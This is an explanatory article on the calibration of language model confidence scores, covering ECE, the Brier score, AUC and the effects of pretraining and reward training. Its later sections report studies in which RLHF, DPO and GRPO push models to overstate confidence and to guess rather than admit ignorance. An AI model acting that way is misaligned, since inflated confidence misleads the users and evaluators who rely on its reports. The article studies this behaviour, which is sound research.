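# Why language models do not give calibrated confidence scores, and how evaluators work without AUC

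## Confidence scores, calibration and ranking

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, for example X-rays into fractured and intact, or messages into acceptable and abusive. Most classifiers return a label and a confidence score, a number that expresses how likely the label is to be correct. Operators set a threshold on the score, so that software handles the cases above it and a human reviews the rest. Evaluators compare the score with the actual error rate and also use it to compute ranking measures, especially AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

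A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do the same sorting if a user puts the case and the question into a prompt. The model replies in text, and if the reply is only "yes", the evaluator has to get a score some other way. Whatever its source, the score can have three independent faults. It can be badly calibrated, meaning that its values do not match how often the answers are right. It can rank cases badly. It can also have low score resolution, meaning that it takes only a handful of distinct values across a test set. Much confusion about language models and AUC comes from treating these faults as the same problem.

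### From logits to text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the network computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit of token k, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again to pick the next one. A high T makes the probabilities more equal, and a T close to zero puts nearly all the probability on the token with the largest logit. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "Yes" and "No", with logits 2 and 0. "Yes" then has a probability of 0.88 at T = 1, 0.73 at T = 2 and 0.98 at T = 0.5. The network computes the same logits in all three cases, which is one reason to be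 careful about calling any of these probabilities the model's confidence.

A language model trained only on next-token prediction is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers usually train it further with example answers, human preferences or rewards until it follows requests, which produces an instruction-tuned model. All training after the next-token stage is called post-training, and it changes the model's probabilities as well as how it responds to requests.

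### Where a score can come from

The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, prompted models for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess was correct. This number, called verbalised confidence, is generated as text like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the procedure makes it correspond to the probabilities inside the network.

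If a provider's interface returns those probabilities, an evaluator can read them directly. For a one-token answer, the score is the token's probability. For a longer answer, the token probabilities can be multiplied, but the product shrinks with every extra token, so Kim and Kang take the geometric mean. For example, three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of about 0.71. An evaluator can also show the model a proposed answer and ask whether it is true or false. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) computes that score as P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

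Sampling consistency needs no access to probabilities. The evaluator asks the model the same question repeatedly and counts how often the answers agree. Matta and colleagues drew 16 answers per question, used a language model to group those with the same meaning, and scored each answer by its group's share of the 16. An answer in a group of 12 scores 0.75, and an answer the model gives all 16 times scores 1.0 even if it is wrong. As they state, treating this share as the probability that an answer is correct assumes that the spread of sampled answers matches the model's uncertainty about the facts.

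Users also notice when a model hedges or refuses to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, count this as a further, behavioural signal. They warn that none of these signals can replace another. The same model's token probabilities can be well calibrated while its stated probabilities are badly calibrated, or the reverse.

### Calibration

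A score is calibrated when confidence agrees with frequency: of 100 answers at 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(answer correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

No finite test set can check this at every p, so evaluators put answers of similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. A plot of the one against the other is a reliability diagram. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

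ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

Bin m holds nₘ of the N answers, accₘ is the share of those nₘ answers that are correct, and confₘ is their mean confidence. The evaluator chooses the number of bins, usually between 10 and 20, and this choice affects the result.

ECE has a loophole. Anyone who quotes the overall accuracy as the confidence for every single answer gets an ECE of zero. The Brier score is harder to game. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

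Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If an answer's true chance of being correct is p and the forecaster reports q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q = p, so reporting the true probability gives the best (lowest) expected score. A rule with that property is called a proper scoring rule. However, the Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are for the model. *Automating data extraction in meta-research* compared models that pull data out of psychology papers. Claude 4.6 Opus had the best Brier score (0.064) and GPT-5 mini the worst (0.112), but the models' ranking by Brier score largely matched their ranking by accuracy, so the paper also reported AUC.

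Most of these tools are older than language models. Glenn Brier published his score in a weather journal in 1950. In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that the neural networks of the day gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. In 2017 Guo and colleagues found that deeper networks were poorly calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, compared with 4.9% for an older five-layer network. They suggested, but did not claim to have proved, that this happens because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly and can then lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities on test images got worse.

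Their remedy was temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T chosen on labelled data that the network did not train on. This reduced the deep network's ECE to 1.3%. The predicted labels did not change, because dividing every logit by the same positive number keeps the largest one largest. People still cite the 2017 paper for the claim that modern networks are overconfident, but that claim is too broad. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) tested newer image models, using the Brier score as a check on ECE. According to the summary in *VOLTA* (2026), two later designs, MLP-Mixer and Vision Transformers, combined high accuracy with good calibration. Calibration depends on a network's design and training, so it has to be measured anew for language models. Developers rarely publish these measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration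 results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Ranking and AUC

AUC came into wide use in radiology. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, use one reader's ratings of 109 CT scans, 51 from patients with disease and 58 from patients without. The reader rated each scan on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". If only "definitely abnormal" counts as positive, the reader catches 33 of the 51 abnormal scans and falsely flags 2 of the 58 normal ones. If "probably abnormal" also counts, the reader catches 44 and falsely flags 13. Each threshold gives one operating point, a true-positive rate paired with a false-positive rate, and the ROC curve joins these points.

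The area under the curve has a meaning that does not mention thresholds. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

The CT data contain 51 × 58 = 2,958 such pairs. The reader gets credit for 2,642 of them, so the AUC is 2,642 / 2,958 = 0.893. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing averages 0.5. Many papers call the same quantity AUROC.

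In work on language models, AUC measures either how well scores rank cases by class, such as fractures above intact bones, or how well they rank the model's right answers above its wrong ones, whatever the class. Psychologists who study how well people judge their own answers call the curve for the second use a Type 2 ROC, and *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* applies it to chatbots under that name. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports typical results. On about 2,500 American medical exam questions, the AUC of stated confidence ranged from 0.51 for Phi-3-Mini, a small model, to 0.70 for GPT-4o, while the AUC of token probabilities was 0.71 and 0.87 for the same two models.

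The two AUCs can differ widely for the same model. Suppose a model labels 90% of the positives and 90% of the negatives correctly and gives every label a confidence of 0.9. Its AUC for class is 0.9, because the labels alone put most pairs in the right order. Its AUC for correctness is 0.5, because a constant confidence can't separate correct labels from wrong ones. If a report gives an AUC of 0.9 without stating what was ranked, the model's confidence could be informative or completely uninformative.

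Ranking by class also requires a conversion that is easy to forget. The model's confidence c refers to the label it chose, whereas class AUC needs the class probability, the probability s that the case is positive. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, state the rule:

s = c if the label is "yes", and s = 1 − c if the label is "no".

Suppose a model answers "no" with 0.95 confidence for a healthy patient and "yes" with 0.55 confidence for a sick one. Both answers are correct, but the healthy patient has the higher raw score, so the pair counts as a ranking error. Converting each score to the probability of "yes" gives 0.05 and 0.55, which puts the patients in the correct order. Sun and colleagues attribute part of the bad reputation of stated confidence to skipping this conversion. After conversion, stated confidence averaged 0.80 across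 25 pairings of a model with a dataset on a class-ranking measure (a normalised area under the precision-recall curve), where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Some of that 0.80 comes from the labels, for the reason given in the last paragraph.

Token probabilities need the same treatment. *MoVa* (2025), a study of how models classify moral values in text, has the model output 0 or 1, rescales the probabilities of the two label tokens to sum to one, and subtracts the result from one when the chosen label is 0. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, which predicts patient outcomes, assigns the token probability P to the outcome the model names and 1 − P to the other.

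The rule assumes that c is confidence in the label. In *Zero-shot multimodal large language models underperform a domain-trained CNN baseline*, Haupt, Weiß and colleagues (2026) asked three models from 2024 whether children's wrist X-rays showed a fracture and how confident the answer was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o gave mostly high numbers with "yes" and mostly low ones with "no", as if the number were already the probability of a fracture. The conversion turns a "no" at 10 into a fracture probability of 0.90, although the reply suggests that a fracture is unlikely. After conversion, all three models had AUCs near 0.5. Their yes/no answers were also hardly better than guessing, so misreading the scores does not fully explain the low AUCs, but it still helps to check the raw numbers for each label before converting them.

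### Two models with the same accuracy

A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated but useless for ranking, or the reverse. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer half of their questions correctly. Model A gives 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, so it ranks them perfectly but is poorly calibrated. Model B gives 0.5 to every answer, so it is calibrated, but its scores do not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

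| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% |
| AUC (right above wrong answers) | 1 | 0.5 |
| ECE | 0.45 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| Distinct values | 2 | 1 |

Model A gives half its answers a confidence of 0.9, and all of them are correct, a gap of 0.1. It gives the other half 0.8, and all of them are wrong, a gap of 0.8. Its ECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.45. With only four bins, both groups fall in the top bin and the ECE drops to 0.35, though the model has not changed. Its AUC is 1 because every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check.

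Model B scores better than Model A on both ECE and the Brier score, but most people would rather use Model A, because its fault can be repaired. With some labelled data, an evaluator can learn that 0.9 means right and 0.8 means wrong, replace the numbers with 1 and 0, and get a perfect score. This takes a more flexible mapping than temperature scaling, which cannot move a confidence from above 0.5 to below it on a two-way choice. No mapping helps Model B, because it gives every answer the same confidence, and a mapping can only change that to another single value. Model B's good calibration also depends on the test set. Matta and colleagues stress that calibration is a property of a score and a test set together, and on an easier set, where Model B got 80% right, its constant 0.5 would have an ECE of 0.3.

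Real models can be both poorly calibrated and poor at ranking their answers by confidence. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, most of them small and open. Each model chose the better of two of its own solutions and stated its confidence, and a panel of three other models served as the judge. Over 17,420 choices, mean confidence was only 0.005 higher when the choice agreed with the panel than when it did not, which is close to Model B's flat ranking. Unlike Model B, the eleven smallest models were also poorly calibrated, with average confidence differing from the rate of agreement by 0.21 to 0.40.

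AUC can be used for language models even though their confidence is uncalibrated, because it depends only on the order of the scores. The scores need not be probabilities, and the radiologist's "probably abnormal" was not one. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that AUC stays the same under any monotonic transformation. *100 instances is all you need* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo, 2024) describes a classifier that is a more extreme example than Model A. It assigns 0.51 to every positive and 0.49 to every negative, and its AUC is 1.

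AUC needs a score for every case, on a scale that is comparable across cases, with enough distinct values to put the cases in order. Language models can fail to meet any of these requirements. Sun and colleagues had to drop two models from one dataset because too many of the replies were malformed. Scores also become less comparable when prompts differ. Kim and Kang found that the average token probability of the same answers rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them, so the ranking in a test set that mixed the two prompts would partly reflect which prompt was used. Models also often give few distinct values. In Haupt and colleagues' study, Gemini 1.5 Pro returned a confidence of 90 for 99.4% of the images. On one of Sun and colleagues' datasets, GPT-4o-mini used only two levels of confidence for all the test cases, and recalibration cannot increase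 the number of levels.

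## Why pretrained models are often calibrated, and when this fails

Most of the coarse, inflated scores described so far came from instruction-tuned models that stated their confidence in text. Base models often do better if the evaluator measures confidence by the probabilities they assign to their answers. Their calibration seems to result from how next-token training scores predictions, even though developers don't train them to be calibrated. Evaluators can use the same explanation to predict where calibration should fail.

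### What the training loss rewards

During pretraining, the network predicts each next token of existing text. Its loss is −log q, where q is the probability it gave to the token that did come next, and training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss. This is the cross-entropy loss, or log loss. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. If the next token is "Yes" with true probability p, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of q, the expected loss is

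−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = p.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is right only 60% of the time on questions where it is 70% confident. On a two-way choice, its expected loss on those questions is 0.696, using natural logarithms. If it lowered its confidence to 60%, the loss would fall to 0.673. It would not have to learn any new facts, only a rule that turns 0.7 into 0.6, and a long training run should already have found a rule that simple.

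Minimising a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample using logistic regression, a simple classifier that fits an S-shaped curve. Each case has a position on a scale, with negative cases spread evenly between −3 and 1 and positive cases between −1 and 3. Any case between −1 and 1 is therefore equally likely to be positive or negative. The fitted curve rises steadily across that range, so it gives nearly all of those cases a probability other than 0.5. An S-shaped curve cannot be flat in the middle and jump at both ends, so even the best-fitting one is miscalibrated.

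A model is guaranteed to be calibrated if no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Błasiok and colleagues call this local optimality. If a model is calibrated, the true frequency among the cases to which it gives probability v is v, and since the loss is proper, no other number would give a lower expected loss. If the true frequency is not v, replacing v with the true frequency lowers the loss. Model B from the previous section, which gave 0.5 to every answer and got half of them right, is locally optimal even though its probabilities don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Model A is not, because all its answers at 0.8 were wrong and relabelling 0.8 as 0 would lower its loss. The paper also proves an approximate version, in which the calibration error is small when smooth relabelling could lower the loss only slightly, and vice versa.

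Large neural networks plausibly meet this condition because a few extra layers are enough to carry out a relabelling, so further training would probably find any relabelling that lowered the loss. Guo and colleagues' image classifiers were overconfident, even though developers commonly train such networks on cross-entropy too. Calibration on new cases requires the loss on new cases to be near a minimum, and those networks trained on so few pictures that lowering the training loss did not achieve this. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text stays close to their training loss, and Nakkiran and colleagues add that developers watch the loss on held-out text and stop training before it rises.

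*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. It considers the set of all texts to which the model gives more than some fixed probability, and defines δ as the difference between the share of training text and the share of the model's own output that fall in this set. δ equals the slope of the loss as one scales the probabilities of the whole set up or down, so if δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss. Checking that δ is zero is a weaker test than ECE because it uses a single threshold, and a model that gives every text the same probability passes it.

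The same paper explains why calibration does not stop a base model from making things up. A model that matches the statistics of its training text will produce birthdays in about the right proportions, including for people whose birthdays it had little chance to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

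### Multiple-choice questions

The early evidence for calibrated language models came largely from multiple-choice tests. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested four of Anthropic's base models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. The prompt labelled the options (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the researchers measured the probability the model gave each letter. The largest models were well calibrated across BIG Bench, a large set of tasks, and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt, but got worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. A 2023 OpenAI chart, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, shows that the base version of GPT-4 was also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions.

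In this multiple-choice format, each option is a single token, so the token's probability is also the answer's probability. Kadavath and colleagues did not expect calibrated probabilities if the model could not see the options, because the probability of one answer could then be split between phrasings such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president".

### From tokens to meanings

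Most questions put to a language model have no lettered options. Asked for the capital of France, a model might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose it gives these three replies probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Each number could be an accurate forecast of how people word the answer, but none of them is the model's confidence that the capital is Paris, which is 0.9. To get that number, one has to add up the probabilities of all the replies that mean the same thing:

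P(meaning k) = Σ p(reply), summed over all replies with meaning k.

Listing every possible reply is impossible, so Nakkiran and colleagues estimate the sum by sampling. They draw 50 replies to each question at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unaltered, and group the replies by meaning. They take the largest group as the model's answer and its share of the 50 replies as the confidence. For short and step-by-step answers in mathematics, a program extracts the final results and compares them as strings. For all other answers, a second language model shortens each reply to its core and checks whether two replies mean the same thing, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" are grouped together.

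This is a form of the sampling consistency that Matta and colleagues used, but it scores only the most common answer. Next-token training never computes these groups, so it is not obvious that the shares should be calibrated.

### How calibration could carry over to meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues explain it with a chain of three claims:

1. If a model can predict how its own answers will be distributed over meanings, then it can easily learn to adjust that distribution.
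2. If an adjustment is easy to learn and would lower the loss, pretraining has already made it.
3. If no adjustment of this kind would lower the loss, the model is calibrated on meanings.

Only the last claim has a full proof. It extends the earlier result about relabelling from single probabilities to whole replies. The adjustment multiplies the probability of every reply in the largest group by the same factor, which depends only on the model's confidence in that group, and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. To bring a confidence of 0.7 down to 0.6, the factor is 9/14, or about 0.64. The proof shows that, for any way of grouping replies, by meaning or otherwise, a model is perfectly calibrated on the largest group if and only if no set of such factors lowers its loss.

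The claim that pretraining has already made the easy adjustments is an assumption, but a fairly modest one. It does not require the best possible model, and related theorems support weaker versions of it.

The remaining claim, about what is easy to learn, is also a conjecture. The difficulty is that a language model writes one token at a time. To make "Paris" less likely as the eventual answer, it has to change the probability of the first token, before the answer exists. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that the required change has a simple form. If f is the factor for the largest group, the new probability of each candidate token is proportional to

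old probability × [1 + (f − 1) · g],

where g is the chance that a reply continuing with that token will end up in the largest group. With f = 0.64, a first token of "Paris" has a g close to 1, so its probability is multiplied by about 0.64. "It's" could still lead to another city. If its g is 0.7, the multiplier is 0.75. A model that can work out g therefore needs only a small addition to make the adjustment. The proof shows that the model could represent the adjustment, which is less than showing that training would find it.

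The condition requires the model to predict which answer it will give, not which answer is correct. Researchers can therefore test it without an answer key, and the theory predicts which models and which kinds of reply should be calibrated.

### The experiments

To test these predictions, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on open models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open-ended questions: GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia) and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen because earlier OpenAI models did poorly on them). Each prompt contained five worked examples, which showed the model whether to answer in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or with a chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer). They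 used chains of thought only for the mathematics questions. They measured calibration error with a smoothed form of ECE.

Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Neither size nor accuracy made a noticeable difference, whereas in the multiple-choice results larger models were better calibrated. A weak model can be calibrated because its 50 replies are spread over many answers, so its confidence is low, as is its accuracy.

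The wording of the replies also mattered little. In the full-sentence condition, the worked examples deliberately varied their phrasing so that the same answer would appear in many forms, and the base models were still calibrated, with few exceptions. This is good evidence that the calibration applies to the meaning of an answer rather than to a particular string. Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident, for reasons covered in the next section.

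### Chain of thought

Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model had a calibration error of 0.02 to 0.03 when it answered directly and 0.20 with a chain of thought. The questions came from the same set in both conditions, so the mathematics does not explain the difference.

The errors were mostly underconfidence. When a base model worked through a GSM8K problem 50 times, its most common answer was almost always correct, but often had only a small plurality. Suppose 30 of the 50 attempts reach the right number and the other 20 make different mistakes. The confidence is 0.6, yet on questions like this the most common answer is right nearly every time. Part of the gap arises because the method measures accuracy by whether the most common answer is correct, but confidence by that answer's share of the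 attempts. Scattered errors can lower the share a good deal without changing which answer is most common.

Nakkiran and colleagues propose, in the abstract of the conference version, that calibration is lost because models cannot predict their final answers before they finish generating. If the question is the capital of France, the first token can already reflect a forecast of the answer. For a problem that takes six steps of arithmetic, the model usually has no such forecast, which is why reasoning helps. Without the forecast, it can't make the adjustment that would correct its confidence. The theory does not predict whether the model will be overconfident or underconfident. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

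The researchers tested this explanation with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. For each GSM8K question, they collected the final answers from 50 of the model's replies, right or wrong. They then trained the adapter to produce those answers directly, without any reasoning, and measured how far its distribution of answers was from the original model's on 2,000 held-out questions. A small distance means the model's answers are easy to predict in advance.

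They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in each of the three answer styles. When the adapter's predictions were close, the original model was well calibrated. The adapter predicted poorly in the chain-of-thought cases, where calibration error was also high. The smallest model was also hard to predict and badly calibrated when it answered in full sentences. This is an exception to the rule that base models are calibrated when they answer directly, but the theory can account for it. The explanation passed this test, but the test covers only 15 combinations of model and answer style, from one family of models and one set of questions, and a correlation can't show that poor self-prediction causes the miscalibration.

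### Unfamiliar questions and long texts

The theory covers only questions drawn from the same distribution as the training data. No one pretrains a model on GSM8K alone, so Nakkiran and colleagues suppose that pretraining data are now broad enough for a model to behave as if it had trained on each test set. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, because a model that has learned what people write will also have learned their misconceptions and may repeat a popular mistake in most of its 50 replies. Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on TruthfulQA, but they gave their models multiple-choice options that included the correct answer.

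The result also applies only to the largest group of replies. If 30 replies name one city and 10 name another, it does not follow that the second city is right 20% of the time. Calibration over every possible meaning would require far more adjustments than we could expect a model to learn.

Base models can also be poorly calibrated on long texts. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compare a model's entropy, the average of −log p on text the model writes, with its log loss, the average on text people write. The two are equal in a calibrated model. They tested base models from four families on Wikipedia passages, stories and programming problems, with up to 1,024 tokens per sample. As the text went on, the log loss per token stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy per token kept rising, which means the models' writing became less predictable.

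Larger models hardly improved on this for ordinary prose but did somewhat better on code. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model sometimes picks a token it rarely saw in training, and everything after it goes off course. A bigger training set makes each known token more familiar but also brings in new rare ones. At the rates they measured for prose, cutting the error to a tenth would take roughly ten billion times as much data.

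If this miscalibration raises the loss, the earlier argument implies that training should have removed it. It probably remains because the correction isn't easy to learn. Rescaling the probabilities of whole texts would work in principle, but it requires summing over every text the model could write. Cao and colleagues prove that a correction that takes less computation exists if something can predict, for each candidate token, how unpredictable the rest of the text will be. Their procedure is impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every token. But it fits the condition in Nakkiran and colleagues' theory that calibration depends on forecasting the model's own output. The drift may also contribute to the underconfidence after a chain of thought, since extra entropy would make the final answers vary more, but neither paper tests this.

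Even where a base model is well calibrated, its confidence does not appear in its reply. A share of 0.7 is calculated from 50 replies, and a user who receives one of them sees only "Paris". Getting the number requires generating the other 49, and a later section discusses whether the benefits justify doing so. Nakkiran and colleagues leave open whether verbalised confidence would be calibrated too. *SelfReflect* (2025) treats describing the spread of answers as a separate skill, and tests whether 20 models can summarise in words the answers they would give if asked many times.

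## How instruction tuning and reinforcement learning make models overconfident

In next-token training, a model's loss is lowest when its probabilities match the frequencies of tokens in the training data. Most later training uses rewards instead, and a model can get the highest reward with probabilities that don't match any frequencies.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. SFT uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining, so the argument for calibration still applies, at least to questions like those in the examples. The next stage introduces rewards. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then trains the language model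 to produce replies that score higher. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the same kind of comparisons without a separate reward model. For mathematics and code, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. RLVR often uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the average of several attempts at the same question.

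### The optimum of reward training

Developers often add a penalty that keeps the new model close to the old one. If r(y) is the reward for a reply y, training looks for the new probabilities that maximise

Σ new(y) · r(y) − β Σ new(y) · log(new(y) / old(y)).

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the model has not changed and grows as it moves away from the old one. The constant β sets the price of moving. Because the probabilities must sum to one, the optimum is where the derivative has the same value for every reply. That makes r(y) − β log(new(y) / old(y)) a constant, and rearranging gives

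new(y) = old(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z,

where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first answer's reward is higher by 1, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the ratio of the first probability to the second by exp(2), or about 7.39. Since 0.7 × 7.39 = 5.17, the first answer's new probability is 5.17 / (5.17 + 0.3), or about 0.945. With β at 0.1, it would be above 0.9999. If 0.7 was the right confidence, the model is now badly overconfident, even though training has optimized the objective correctly.

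Nakkiran and colleagues use the same kind of adjustment in their theory of base models, where it lowers the loss only if it brings confidence closer to the true frequency. In reward training, the formula for the factor includes the reward and β but not the true frequency. Real training runs stop before the optimum, and some have no KL penalty, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

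DPO fits the frequency with which people prefer one reply to another. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) contrasts this with SFT, which fits the probability of the reply itself. If 70% of people prefer reply A to reply B, DPO's loss is lowest when the ratio of A's probability to B's has grown by a factor of (0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β), which is about 4,800 at β = 0.1. If everyone prefers A, the loss keeps falling however large the ratio becomes.

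### Reward models that prefer high confidence

Reward models can favour a reply because it states high confidence, even when its answer is no better. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took RewardBench, a dataset that pairs a better reply with a worse one, and added a random confidence score to each reply (7 to 10 for high confidence, 0 to 3 for low). Their main test used a reward model built for PPO and a DPO model, whose probabilities imply a reward. When two replies differed only in the score, both models consistently preferred the higher score, even on the dataset's worse replies. When the worse reply had the high score and the better one had the low score, both models chose the worse reply much more often than they did without scores.

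Preference datasets rarely include replies with a stated confidence, so the reward models are unlikely to have learned this bias from direct examples. They may have generalised from a human preference for assertive wording, but the experiment does not show that the bias came from the people who made the comparisons.

Language models trained on such rewards state higher confidence. Leng and colleagues asked four models to rate their confidence in their answers from 0 to 10 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The two SFT models used a range of scores, while the versions trained further with PPO or DPO gave mostly high scores.

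To check that the reward model was responsible, the researchers fine-tuned it to prefer high confidence on better replies and low confidence on worse ones, then ran PPO with it. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered the ECE of Llama3-8B on the GSM8K arithmetic problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. A control run with the same confidence prompts but the original reward model was less well calibrated. This is fairly direct evidence that biased reward models inflate stated confidence, though it does not show how the probabilities of the answers themselves change.

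### Concentration on one answer

A reward for correctness can also raise confidence too far. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to its preferred answer on each of a large set of two-way questions, and is right on 70% of them but cannot tell which. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the preferred answer earns 0.7 on average and the alternative 0.3, a difference of 0.4. With β at 0.5, the formula raises the model's confidence from 0.7 to 0.84, but the answer is still right only 70% of the time. The formula also raises a well-calibrated 0.9 to 0.98, and leaves only a confidence of 0.5 unchanged.

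Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) state in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that, without a KL penalty, expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on a single correct response. Spreading the probability over several correct responses earns the same reward, but if those responses all end in the same answer, the model's confidence in that answer is still 1. Such certainty would be justified on the training questions, but Ma and colleagues argue that it carries over to similar new questions that the model gets wrong.

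They measured the change by running GRPO on Qwen3-8B, an open model that had already been post-trained. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during training, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49.0% to 60.4%, and the ECE of confidence based on token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248. An overconfident model can lower its ECE simply by getting more answers right, so this drop does not by itself show that the model's confidence became more reliable. A measure that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (The paper's formula for this measure can never give a value above the ECE, so the researchers probably averaged over the overconfident bins alone.) The AUC for separating right from wrong answers fell from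 0.796 to 0.749.

When a model's probabilities concentrate near 0 and 1, its scores also have lower resolution. Xie and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether its own trivia answers were correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Only about 6% of the questions got a score between 0.1 and 0.9, so moving a threshold within that range barely changed which answers it flagged. Reinforcement learning was the last stage of this model's training, but Xie and colleagues did not test the model before that stage, so the result does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the shortage of intermediate scores.

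### Rewards that make guessing free

If a model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Any guess that might be right therefore has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. A guess with a 10% chance of being right, for example, has an expected reward of 0.1 instead of 0. Many benchmarks grade answers the same way.

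The reward also does not depend on any confidence the model states. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so many questions were hard or impossible to answer from the text. They used GRPO with no KL penalty and a reward based only on whether the answer was correct, then asked the trained model for its confidence. It answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUC of 0.50.

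A model that states 100% confidence every time would get these numbers. Its ECE and Brier score would both equal its error rate, here 37%, and its AUC would be 0.5. The same pattern holds on six other datasets, where average accuracy was 53.9%, the ECE and Brier score were both 0.46, and the AUC was again 0.50. Training had not rewarded the model for stating 100% or any other confidence.

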